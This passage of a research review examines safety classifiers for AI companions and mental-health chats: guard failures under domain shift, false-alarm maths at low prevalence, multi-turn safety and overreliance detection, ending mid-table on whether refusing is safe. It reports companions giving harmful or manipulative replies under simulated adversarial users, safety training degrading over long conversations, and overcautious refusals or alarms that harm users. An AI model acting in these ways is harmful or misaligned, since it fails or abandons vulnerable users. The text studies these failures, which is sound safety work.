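Meta's Llama Guard scored zero on all four relational harms even though the researchers had given it written definitions of them. The definitions may have made it worse, since its score for telling unsafe replies from safe ones fell from 35.4 with its own categories to 26.4 with the new ones. The zeros for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are weaker evidence. Liao and colleagues list that result under the new policy, but they also describe Qwen3Guard as keeping its own fixed template, so it may never have received the new definitions. Only gpt-oss-safeguard, which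 OpenAI designed to apply whatever policy a developer writes, improved with the new policy, from 48.2 to 58.5.

A general chatbot, GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better with the same definitions, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did nearly as well. CompanionGuard, which is the same Llama Guard model after about half an hour of further training on 16,846 of the examples, did best overall. The original model's zero scores therefore came from its training, not a lack of capacity.

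Further training helped more with some harms than others. Control and infidelity are often visible in the reply, for example as an order or a declaration of love for someone else. Whether a reply disregards the user depends on what the user feels and how much it matters to them, and CompanionGuard scored only 24 on this category. The general chatbots showed the same pattern.

A safety classifier can also miss harms in a category with a familiar name. Llama Guard scored only 15 on self-harm and suicide, which general guard models usually cover. In the companion taxonomy, this category includes failing to respond safely to someone in imminent crisis, and a reply can fail in this way without containing anything dangerous.

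CompanionGuard's score should be discounted somewhat, because its test examples came from the same pipeline as its training examples. The researchers kept related examples on the same side of the split, but the same language models played the users and the same judge supplied the labels in both sets. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed almost perfectly with human annotators (0.95, where 1 is perfect) when both knew which harm to look for. The task is much harder without that knowledge. When Claude Sonnet 5 acted as a guard, it correctly classified only 72% of the test examples as safe or unsafe, even though it had supplied the labels itself.

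The mix of examples also inflates F1. About 62% of the test examples are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every reply would have an F1 of 76.2 for telling unsafe from safe. CompanionGuard scored 77.5. That score and its accuracy of 73.5% together imply that it caught 74% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. This is much more useful than flagging everything, but CompanionGuard is far from ready to run unattended.

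Liao and colleagues also tested the guard on two outside collections of real companion conversations. On CompanionHarm, which uses the same 13 categories, its macro-F1 was 19.1, barely above the 17.3 of Llama Guard with the new definitions. The published figures imply that it caught about 32% of the unsafe conversations there, compared with 17% for Llama Guard. On AICompanionBench, it scored 41.5, compared with 23.3 for Llama Guard. The specialised training therefore helped somewhat on real conversations, but a developer who relied on the 68.3 would have greatly overestimated how well the guard would perform on them.

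Part of the drop may come from differences in what counts as harm. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) told their judges to count sexual conversations as harmful even where the user enjoyed them. Liao and colleagues used a definition that centres on unwanted advances, minors, and explicit or exploitative material. A guard that applies one definition perfectly can still be scored as wrong on some conversations under the other.

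### Unfamiliar wording

Even when a classifier has the right category, people in the new domain may phrase things differently from its training examples. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show how much this matters. The researchers ran OpenAI's general moderation model on two sets of messages, some from people in a mental health crisis. It caught 88.2% of the crises in one set and 41.9% in the other.

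The set with the low score contains 1,800 messages that language models wrote to imitate real texting. More than half have spelling or grammar errors, and many use shorthand. About 9% of the crisis messages use slang or disguised terms, such as "unalive" for killing oneself or "relief lines" for self-harm scars. The other set has 794 human-written messages from a safety dataset published by NVIDIA.

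But the two sets also cover different harms. The NVIDIA messages concern only suicide and self-harm, while the simulated ones cover eight types of crisis. OpenAI's model did worst on types outside its intended use, as its sensitivity for each type shows:

| Type of crisis | Share caught by OpenAI's model |
|---|---|
| Neglect | 9.7% |
| Psychosis | 20.8% |
| Eating disorder | 27.2% |
| Substance misuse | 35.0% |
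| Abuse | 49.3% |
| Suicide | 67.5% |
| Self-harm | 70.2% |
| Violence towards others | 91.6% |

On suicide and self-harm alone, the model caught about 69% of the simulated crises, compared with 88% in the NVIDIA set. So more than half of the original 46-point gap comes from the taxonomy. Wording could explain the remaining 19 points, but the sets also differ in length and in who or what wrote the messages. Nelson and colleagues did not report separate results for slang or misspellings.

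The study mainly evaluated a crisis filter made by Verily, a health technology company owned by Alphabet. The filter caught 99.0% of the simulated crises and 98.2% of those in the NVIDIA set. Verily paid for the study, and eight of the nine authors work for the company and own shares in it. Two of those employees, both clinicians, labelled the simulated messages. The NVIDIA result is more persuasive because Verily did not create those messages, although one of the two clinicians helped relabel them.

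The filter's specificity fell from 0.992 on the simulated messages to 0.859 on the NVIDIA set. Verily's harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance and test results, which are easy to tell from a crisis. The harmless messages in the NVIDIA set came from a collection of mental health material, and more of them probably resembled a crisis. A team that measures specificity on appointment requests will learn little about how well the filter would work in a companion whose users talk about their sadness every day.

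Role-play causes a similar problem. Ren and colleagues had 20 general language models judge 2,123 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. In one harmless example, the user and Replika act out a horror story, and the user writes "as the man drags me away, my screams fall quiet". Some models labelled it physical aggression. Individual models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the 465 harmless conversations. All 20 had a precision below 80% on manipulation.

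These error rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday conversations. Ren and colleagues included only conversations that at least four of six smaller models had flagged as unsafe, so the harmless ones were unusually misleading. One person also set the final labels after seeing the models' answers. Even so, the rates ranged from 3% to 90% across models given the same conversations and instructions, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

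### How many alarms are real?

A classifier can keep its sensitivity and specificity after a move and still become much less useful, because precision also depends on prevalence. If p is the share of messages that are real crises, then

precision = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The first term is the number of crises the classifier catches, and the second is the number of harmless messages it flags by mistake. The next table applies the formula to 100,000 messages, using the Verily filter's sensitivity of 0.990 and specificity of 0.992.

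| Prevalence | Real crises | Crises caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the simulated set) | 50,000 | 49,500 | 400 | 99% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,980 | 784 | 72% |
| 0.15% | 150 | 148.5 | 799 | 16% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 49.5 | 800 | 6% |

Once crises are rare, making them rarer reduces the number of real alarms but hardly changes the number of false ones, because nearly all messages are already harmless. A clinic that sees crises in 2% of its messages could therefore be satisfied with a filter that would swamp the staff of a general assistant with false alarms.

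The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about this share of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". But the Verily filter screens messages, and most of what those users write may have nothing to do with suicide. OpenAI's estimate for messages is lower, at 0.05%, even though it counts both explicit and implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, only about one alarm in 17 would be real.

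The filter would still perform poorly if we counted users instead of messages. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week would have a 33% chance of setting off at least one false alarm if the filter's mistakes were independent. In practice, false alarms would cluster among people who often write about dark subjects, so fewer people would be affected, but some of them repeatedly.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. One reason for caution is that a classifier's errors can distort any count that relies on it. If the true rate were 0.05% and a company counted only the Verily filter's alarms, it would get 0.85%, which is 17 times the true rate. People have to check a sample of the alarms before anyone can treat such a count as a prevalence.

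At low prevalence, small differences in specificity also have a large effect on precision, the share of alarms that are real. Nelson and colleagues tested only 900 harmless simulated messages, and the filter wrongly flagged seven, so the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from 0.984 to 0.996. At a prevalence of 0.15%, precision would be about 9% at the lower limit and about 27% at the upper limit. With the specificity measured on the NVIDIA messages, it would be about 1%.

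#### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, and the right balance depends on what the system does after an alarm. If only the prevalence has changed, a developer can correct the scores without retraining. Suppose a score is an accurate probability in data where half the messages are crises. For a new prevalence p,

new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

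A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the new odds are 9 × 0.0015 / 0.9985 = 0.0135, a probability of only 1.3%. The original score would have to be 0.9985 for an alarm to have an even chance of being real. Few test sets contain enough examples to show whether a classifier can distinguish 0.9985 from 0.99.

The correction also assumes that harmless messages look the same in both places, which often isn't true. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a crisis detector at Cerebral, a US online mental health care company. The system first kept only messages that contained at least one of a long list of crisis terms. A simple statistical model then scored those messages, and staff reviewed every alarm.

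In an early test on 481 messages, about a third of them crises, the model had a specificity of 0.12. In live use in October 2022, its specificity was 0.97 on the messages that passed the word list. The researchers had taken the early test's harmless messages from the seven days before a crisis, when patients were often already distressed. Everyday messages, such as thanks for arranging a meeting, were much easier to classify. The classifier therefore looked better in the new setting, and a decision based on the first test would have kept a useful system out of service.

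Only 0.55% of the 102,471 live messages were crises, yet the system caught 97.5% of them, and 66% of its alarms were real. It raised only about 280 false alarms on some 102,000 harmless messages, an overall specificity of about 0.997. The time before a specialist looked at a crisis message fell from an average of more than nine hours to a daily median of 8 to 13 minutes. A detector can therefore be useful even when crises are rare, at least where patients are writing to their own clinicians and trained staff can check each alarm.

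### Why some classifiers carry over

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of guard models across domains. The researchers collected more than 150 real policies from eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, coding, cybersecurity and general regulation. They used language models to write messages that broke a rule and similar messages that did not, then tested 19 guard models on these messages.

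Many guards did well in one domain and badly in another. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 65.9 on rules for online communities and 5.3 on rules from the EU's AI Act. Results within a domain were more consistent, so a guard that did well on messaging platforms usually did well on streaming services too. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B did well in every domain, with scores from 63.8 on coding to 90.4 on finance.

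Half of the benchmark's examples are unsafe, so flagging everything would score an F1 of 67, slightly more than Llama Guard 4 achieved on online communities. Guessing at random would score 50. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 did about as well as guessing, scoring between 46 and 52 in every domain, but Kang and colleagues cite it as evidence that small guards can match larger ones.

Performance also varied between harms in the same domain. On Instagram's rules, the guards averaged 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. Llama Guard's average score rose from 29.4 in the first version to 60.5 in the fourth, but its score for hate speech fell from 77.7 to 73.4 between the third and the fourth. An upgrade that widens a guard's coverage can therefore make it worse on a particular harm. The benchmark has no domain for care or companionship, and some of its authors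 work at Virtue AI, a company that sells AI security products.

The best evidence that a guard can work in a new domain comes from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026). Their guard, PolicyGuard-4B, takes a rule and a record of an AI agent's actions on a website, and predicts whether the agent broke the rule. One rule, for example, forbids clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. The researchers trained the guard on four types of website and tested it on a fifth, leaving out each of the five types in turn. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the familiar types and 90.8% on the unfamiliar ones, and F1 fell from 93.2 to 90.9.

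That is a small loss, and there was little room to do better, since people who relabelled a sample of the benchmark agreed with its labels 89.8% of the time. General safety guards failed on the same benchmark. The best reached an accuracy of only 57.5%, and several versions of Llama Guard labelled almost everything a violation.

In these tests, though, only the website changed. The guard still received an explicit rule and a list of clicks and inputs in a standard form, and the same pipeline had produced the rules and labels for all five sites. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested PolicyGuard-4B on two other benchmarks. It scored 72.0 on DynaBench, which also supplies a policy with each case. It scored 7.1 on ATBench, where the agent records are in another format and the guard must judge whether they are unsafe in general.

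To build a guard that could handle such changes of format, Pham and colleagues presented each of 1,000 safety cases in up to five forms: a request, a reply, a conversation, the record of one agent, and the record of several agents working together. They trained the guard, UniGuard-0.6B, to represent different forms of the same case in similar ways, and penalised it for being more confident about one form than its accuracy across the others justified.

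| Benchmark | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 9.8 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench | 56.7 | 74.9 |

The gain on PolicyGuardBench, the benchmark built by Wen and colleagues, is less impressive than it looks, because about 42% of its cases are violations and a guard that flagged everything would score roughly 60. UniGuard's closer match between confidence and accuracy may matter more for reuse. Each openly available guard that Pham and colleagues tested had an average gap of more than 30 points between its confidence and its accuracy on at least one unfamiliar benchmark. UniGuard's gap was between 6 and 10 points. A developer who sends doubtful cases to a person needs the guard to report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, because an overconfident guard's errors will go through without review.

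Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard can handle new kinds of harm. Its training included agent records and conversations, though not in the formats of the test benchmarks. UniGuard and PolicyGuard both succeeded when they had either been given the rule to apply or been trained on the kind of variation they later encountered. With companions, Llama Guard was given definitions, but it had not been trained to apply new ones, and the relational harms were unlike those in its training.

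A guard's ability to read a new rule helps most when the rule describes something observable. Given a rule that a companion must not profess love for someone else, current general chatbots will detect most violations. A rule against disregarding the user's feelings is just as easy to write, but GPT-5.6 Luna's F1 on that harm was only 12.9.

To find out why a guard fails, a developer can rewrite known harms in the new users' words and check whether the guard still catches them. The developer can also test the guard on the new domain's own harms, described as plainly as possible. If the guard still misses them, wording is not the main problem. Measuring how common harms are and how often the guard raises false alarms requires a random sample of real traffic and people qualified to label it. If 0.05% of messages are harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about five cases, enough to show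 that they are rare but far too few to measure how many the guard misses.

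## Do safeguards tested on single messages work over long conversations?

Safeguards tested on single messages don't work reliably over long conversations. The signs that a user is in trouble may be scattered over many messages, none of them alarming alone. An AI companion's replies may also add up to harm even when each one is harmless. A model has more chances to produce a bad reply in a longer conversation, and its safety training may become less effective as the conversation grows. Each of these problems needs its own test, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

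### Signs that only add up together

Suppose that 1% of an assistant's users need help with depression, and that they are three times as likely as other users to mention sleeping badly. Someone who mentions it has a 2.9% chance of needing help, which is too low for any sensible alarm. Now suppose the same person also mentions avoiding friends, skipping meals, struggling to concentrate and enjoying nothing, and that each remark is equally informative. The odds rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the probability reaches 71%. A classifier that scored each message separately would arrive at about 2.9% five times. (The 71% assumes that the remarks are independent. Tired people also concentrate badly, so the real figure would be lower.)

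Professional risk assessors add such signs up. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a British domestic abuse checklist on which 14 "yes" answers normally lead to a meeting of several agencies. It also cites a Home Office analysis of domestic homicide reviews, in which some police risk assessments had covered only the reported incident. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if someone had considered the earlier assessments together.

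Even people who come to ask for help often disclose things gradually. In a study of 35 consultations with British family doctors, only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. The others often left out worries about a diagnosis or facts about their social circumstances. Some women who had experienced domestic abuse told a friend or relative only after that person noticed something wrong and asked. A user who wants help with a shopping list has even less reason to start by describing their mental health.

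A classifier that reads the whole conversation, like the one Areias and colleagues built, could in principle combine signs from different messages. Whether it does so depends on its training and can't be tested with single messages.

### The same remarks, together or apart

Peart and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested what happens when only the timing of the signs changes. They wrote a script in which a young person asks for help answering a friend's invitation, captioning holiday photos, cooking with pasta and an egg, working out a budget, and planning a weekend away. They then added five remarks suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, in a mild, medium or serious version, which made nine scenarios. In the mildest depression scenario, the user mentions keeping to themselves, a foggy brain, little appetite, low motivation and poor sleep. The user never explicitly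 mentions a crisis, such as a plan for suicide, in any scenario.

In one version of each conversation, the user's 21st message contained all five remarks. In the other, the user made one remark at each of turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Both versions had the same length and everyday requests, so the comparison isolates the effect of spreading the remarks out from the effect of conversation length.

Three support workers from a community mental health service in London helped write the remarks and a five-step scale of responses. The steps are no acknowledgement, sympathy only, a gentle suggestion of support, a firm instruction to seek it, and putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the workers independently chose the response they would expect in each scenario. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the weaker response in the other three. Spreading the remarks out changed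 only one worker's expected response, in one scenario.

The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models, including control conversations without any of the remarks. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each reply to the 21st message. The table shows how often a reply was at least as strong as the support workers expected, and how often it at least gently suggested support.

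| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks apart | Suggested support, together | Suggested support, apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |

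Despite its 3% result, GPT-5.5 suggested some support in 71% of the conversations with scattered remarks, but the support workers wanted something firmer in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 more often missed the distress altogether. When the remarks were scattered, 57% of its replies acknowledged no distress, compared with 1% when the remarks came together.

Peart and colleagues had edited the combined remarks to read like one natural message. To check whether the editing had caused the effect, they repeated the test with the scattered remarks copied word for word into the final message. The effect shrank somewhat for Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 but remained in all six models.

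An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, which the Oxford researchers review, found a similar pattern. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when a single prompt contained all of a user's messages about suicide risk, and in 50% when the same messages were spread over a five-turn conversation. But the single prompt also told the assistants to consider every earlier statement, which may explain some of the difference.

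#### How far to trust the gap

The scoring may exaggerate the effect of scattering the remarks, because it grades only the reply at turn 21. A model that asked at turn 6 whether the user was all right would get no credit. The scripted user would answer "it's 3 photos, beach and a sunset", and a considerate person might then hesitate to ask again. Also grading the replies at the four earlier turns would show how much of the gap this explains.

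The standard rests on the judgement of two people from one service. Other experts might choose differently. Peart and colleagues cite another study in which three psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated 360 chatbot replies. The score also doesn't penalise overreaction. A stronger reply than expected counts as a success, so a model that halted every task to raise a safety concern would score 100%. Peart and colleagues recommend that future tests include mild remarks that don't add up to a safety concern, to catch models that interrupt ordinary conversations.

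The judge and the two best models all come from Anthropic, so the judge could be biased towards those models. However, the first author graded 80 of the replies without knowing whether the remarks had been sent together or separately, and agreed closely with the judge (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

#### What the differences between models imply

Claude Opus 5 met the standard in 87% of the conversations with scattered remarks, while four of the six models given the same script failed almost every time, so scattering the remarks does not make failure unavoidable. A test with all the remarks in one message would not have predicted which models would do well. GPT-5.5 scored 59% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 68% on that test, but they scored 3% and 59% when the remarks were scattered. A developer who kept the same policy and classifiers but replaced one of these models with the other could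 lose or gain most of this protection without seeing much change in a single-message test.

Peart and colleagues suggest that the developers' written policies may be one cause. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should protect the user's interests and offer information the user would want but hasn't requested. OpenAI's policy is that the assistant must never override what the user or developer has asked for. A model trained on the second policy might respond to a message that only describes troubles, yet not address the same troubles when they accompany a request for a recipe. The study can't confirm this. The researchers propose running one model under two system prompts, one instructing it to attend to the user's wellbeing without being asked and the other instructing it to help only with the request.

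They also suggest that safeguards have inherited mental health services' focus on acute crisis. A company can write a rule for an explicit statement of suicidal intent, test it and defend it in court, but a rule for five passing remarks is harder to write. This would help explain why four models often fell short even when all the remarks came in one message.

### Does each turn get riskier?

Liao and colleagues measured how often conversations with AI companions were unsafe at different lengths. Their benchmark, CompanionEval, also supplied the training data for CompanionGuard. It has 1,300 settings, 100 for each of the 13 harms in their taxonomy. Each setting combines a simulated user, a companion character suited to that user, and a situation that could bring out the harm. Ten models played the companion in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, generated separately for each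 length. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, rising to 19.7% at three turns, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven.

It is tempting to conclude that companions become more dangerous as a conversation goes on. But longer conversations would contain more failures even if the risk never changed. If every turn independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in K turns is

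P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.098 and K = 7, the formula gives 51%. The observed figure was 28%, so the total rose much more slowly than it would if the risk were the same at every turn. Part of the gap comes from averaging very different models. Applying the formula to each model's own one-turn rate and then averaging gives 44%, which is still far above 28%. Only MiniMax-M3 did worse than the formula predicted for it, at 18.5% against a predicted 17.0%.

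The published figures also allow two rough estimates of the risk at each stage of a conversation. The first compares the share of conversations still safe at successive lengths. That share fell from 74.9% at five turns to 71.9% at seven, so the average risk per turn was about 2% (1 − √(0.719 / 0.749)). The second uses only the seven-turn conversations and the turn at which the judge first found a violation.

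| Turns | Risk per turn, comparing lengths | Risk per turn, from the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Both estimates fall after the third turn. They differ for the first turn, although the conversation's later length should not affect how often the first exchange goes wrong. One possible reason is that a judge reading a longer conversation quotes a later, more blatant reply instead of a doubtful first one.

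The average can fall even if no particular conversation becomes safer, because the combinations of model and situation most likely to fail do so early, and those still safe at turn six are less likely to fail. The overall chance of a harmful reply may matter more to a user than the trend. Almost three times as many conversations contained a harmful reply by the seventh turn as by the first, so testing single replies greatly understates the risk of a whole conversation, even if the seventh reply is no worse than the first.

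These rates describe simulated users who are trying to make the companion fail. The model playing the user was told which harm the test was about and instructed to keep "advancing the pressure" when the companion deflected or reassured. In a smaller trial with three companion models, 18.7% of conversations were unsafe when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, compared with 5.1% when GPT-4o mini did. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini 3.8 Flash because it produced the most failures, which makes sense for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often ordinary users encounter them. Some of the companion characters may also have raised the rates, since the instructions for writing them allowed roles such as a possessive lover.

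Liao and colleagues report that even the five safest models did worse on relational harms (9.5% unsafe) than on the other nine categories (6.4%). Infidelity accounts for nearly all of the difference. The other relational harms (disregard, control and manipulation) average about 6.5%.

The subject of a conversation can matter at least as much as its length. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the companion app Replika with nine simulated users who had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder. After 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges, each user went through risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each. Overall, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, but the figure reached 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food they had eaten. Replika often mirrored what users said or treated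 it as normal. Its tone was mostly curious or caring and almost never disapproving, so a check for hostile or abusive language would find little wrong with such replies.

### What developers report

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but eventually, after many messages, giving an answer that breaks its rules. The problem in the Oxford study is different because its users, unlike the one in OpenAI's example, never state the danger plainly.

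Two months later, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of responses that complied with the company's policies in difficult conversations. The share rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in a new set of long conversations, selected because they were likely to cause failures.

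These figures are compatible with GPT-5.5's 3% in the Oxford study. The one long-conversation test that OpenAI describes in any detail involved users asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so it measured whether the model kept refusing, not whether it connected scattered remarks. OpenAI also used a different standard, compliance with its own policies. It relied mostly on automated graders, and the clinicians who reviewed a sample of responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

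OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) comes closer to the Oxford problem. It describes new training to recognise warning signs that emerge over a conversation, and introduces safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The work covers only these acute dangers, while most of the Oxford scenarios involved less urgent or different problems, such as a controlling boyfriend.

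Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in June and July 2026, after that announcement, but they used it through OpenAI's programming interface, with no system prompt and with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Their tests probably did not include the safety summaries. By contrast, OpenAI had said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to reasoning models. ChatGPT may therefore do better than the 3% result. A company that builds its own companion on the same model is closer to the Oxford conditions, because it gets the model without most of the safeguards OpenAI has put around it.

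In December 2025, Anthropic reported a similar difference between single messages and conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. Its failure rate was ten times as high in the longer scenarios, though length may not be the whole reason, because the two tests used different material and criteria. An older model, Claude Opus 4.1, responded appropriately in only 56% of the longer scenarios.

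Newer models do not always improve on this. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on its own website. Another company using the same models would need to write and test an equivalent prompt.

Outside testing of the finished product gives some reassurance about explicit crises. The US non-profit Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude using accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered crisis resources and maintained its position even when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

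### Detecting overreliance

Some harms develop over weeks, through replies that nobody would object to individually. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, some of whom were given an assistant designed to be sycophantic. By the end, those participants were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the assistant as from close friends and family.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for signs of such dependence in real conversations. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They used earlier research to derive 14 behaviours that might indicate it, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified, or saying that no one else can meet one's needs. They kept these separate from 35 kinds of relational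 harm, meaning bad outcomes connected with the relationship, such as distress or loss of confidence. Annotators labelled 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI.

At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only about one user message in ten. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages showing these behaviours. A random sample of messages would therefore give a poor idea of how many users were affected, and how badly.

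Nguyen and colleagues found observable harm in only 12 of the 114 conversations. A system that intervened at the first sign of overreliance would do so in 72 of the 114, and annotators could see harm in at most one in six of those, though some harm may have left no trace in the chats. The most common sign, treating the AI as a genuine companion, appeared in 81% of the 72 and is close to what a companion app is for.

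The researchers also tested whether three open language models could find the behaviours automatically. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the target of an F1 of at least 70 on the behaviour itself and at least 80 averaged over its presence and absence. The best result for deferring to the AI's emotional judgement was 93. No set-up found any case of the two rarest behaviours, compulsively returning to the AI and feeling no need to talk to other people. These are among the most worrying signs, but they had only one and five examples respectively, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model could learn to detect them.

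Live monitoring would be harder than this test for several reasons. The models saw up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a system that has to respond immediately would not have. The researchers also chose the best set-up for each behaviour using the same data they used to report its score, which tends to inflate the score. Finally, one in five test messages was a real case. If the detector for emotional deference had a sensitivity and precision of 93% in that mix, it would have wrongly flagged 1.75% of the other messages. In the full set of conversations, only 87 of 12,726 user messages showed this behaviour, so at the same error rates only about 27% of the detector's alarms would be real. Ordinary messages might cause fewer false alarms, because half of the test's negative examples were deliberately difficult.

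Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding to recurring combinations of signs, and starting gently. If a user keeps deferring to the companion, the companion might ask what they think before giving its own view. If the user starts treating it as their only support, it might encourage them to consider other people. More intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, since a false alarm can disrupt a relationship that the user finds helpful. Supervising whole interactions also means analysing and perhaps storing very intimate conversations, and the researchers warn that companies could reuse the results to increase engagement.

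Even these data cover little of the time over which dependence might grow. Only 63 of the donors supplied usable dates, and half of their chat histories spanned about two and a half hours or less. Researchers would have to follow the same users for months and ask about their lives outside the app to learn whether early signs of overreliance predict later harm.

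## Is refusing or stopping still safe when someone needs help?

Refusing when in doubt is safe only if it does the user little harm, as is usually the case in narrow tasks. When Dynamic Response, the assistant that proposes actions from a fixed set, falls back to a cautious answer, the user normally suffers no more than a delay, so its developers can have it hold back in most cases of doubt. But someone who tells an AI companion that they want to die may have told nobody else. Refusing to discuss it, reciting a script or ending the conversation can itself harm them.

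### How experts rate a cautious reply

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience of mental health problems to write a scale that rates chatbots' replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, a reply that changes the subject or offers platitudes scores 2. A caring reply scores 3 if it gives no crisis line, does not check for immediate danger and does not follow up. To score 5, the chatbot must do all three and suit its suggestions to the user's age and location.

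The scale also penalises overreaction. If the user is not in crisis, a reply that assumes a crisis and frightens them scores 1, the same as a reply that encourages suicide. So treating every sad message as an emergency doesn't make a chatbot safe on this scale.

The researchers had five language models answer 2,044 messages three times each, and used GPT-4o mini to grade the replies. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, 1.1% of GPT-4o mini's replies were harmful, compared with 0.35% of GPT-5 nano's. The models differed much more in the middle of the scale, where about 27% of GPT-4o mini's replies scored between 2.3 and 3.6, compared with 0.35% of GPT-5 nano's. A kind reply that omits the safety steps would score roughly in that range. Counting only harmful replies would have missed most of the difference.

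GPT-4o mini's grades were within one point of a human expert's in 84% of cases, while two experts' grades were that close in 95%. The models saw each message without any earlier conversation, so the study does not measure the effect of abruptly ending a long conversation.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Decision theory gives a simple rule for when to intervene, for instance by stopping the conversation and showing a crisis message. Let p be the probability that the user is in danger. Intervening costs F if the user is fine (a false alarm), and carrying on costs M if the danger is real (a miss). The expected cost is (1 − p)F for intervening and pM for carrying on, so intervening is better when

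p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. The second ratio suits a task in which refusing does almost no harm.

Suppose a developer keeps the 0.01 threshold after moving to a domain where an unnecessary interruption does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 4. If a user has a 5% chance of being in danger, the system will intervene, with an expected harm of 0.95, although carrying on would have an expected harm of only 0.20. A miss may also be worse in care than in the old domain, which would push the threshold back down. The developer therefore has to re-estimate both harms and the probability of danger, p, which depends on how common real cases are among the new users.

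The rule assumes that intervening fully protects a person in danger. A refusal may not. If refusing someone in real danger still costs D, the threshold becomes

p > F / (F + M − D)

With F = 1, M = 4 and D = 3, the probability of danger needed to justify refusing rises from 0.20 to 0.50. If a refusal leaves the person as badly off as a miss, refusing is never worth it, however certain the danger. A more sensitive classifier would not help in that case, because detecting the danger would only lead to a refusal that leaves the person just as badly off.

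The system could also stay in the conversation and ask a question. Suppose asking causes a harm of 0.1 through annoyance or awkwardness, and that 80% of people in danger and 10% of other people give a worrying answer. The system intervenes only after a worrying answer, and intervention again works fully. The next table shows which action has the lowest expected harm at each probability of danger.

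| False alarm : miss | Carry on | Ask | Intervene at once |
|---|---|---|---|
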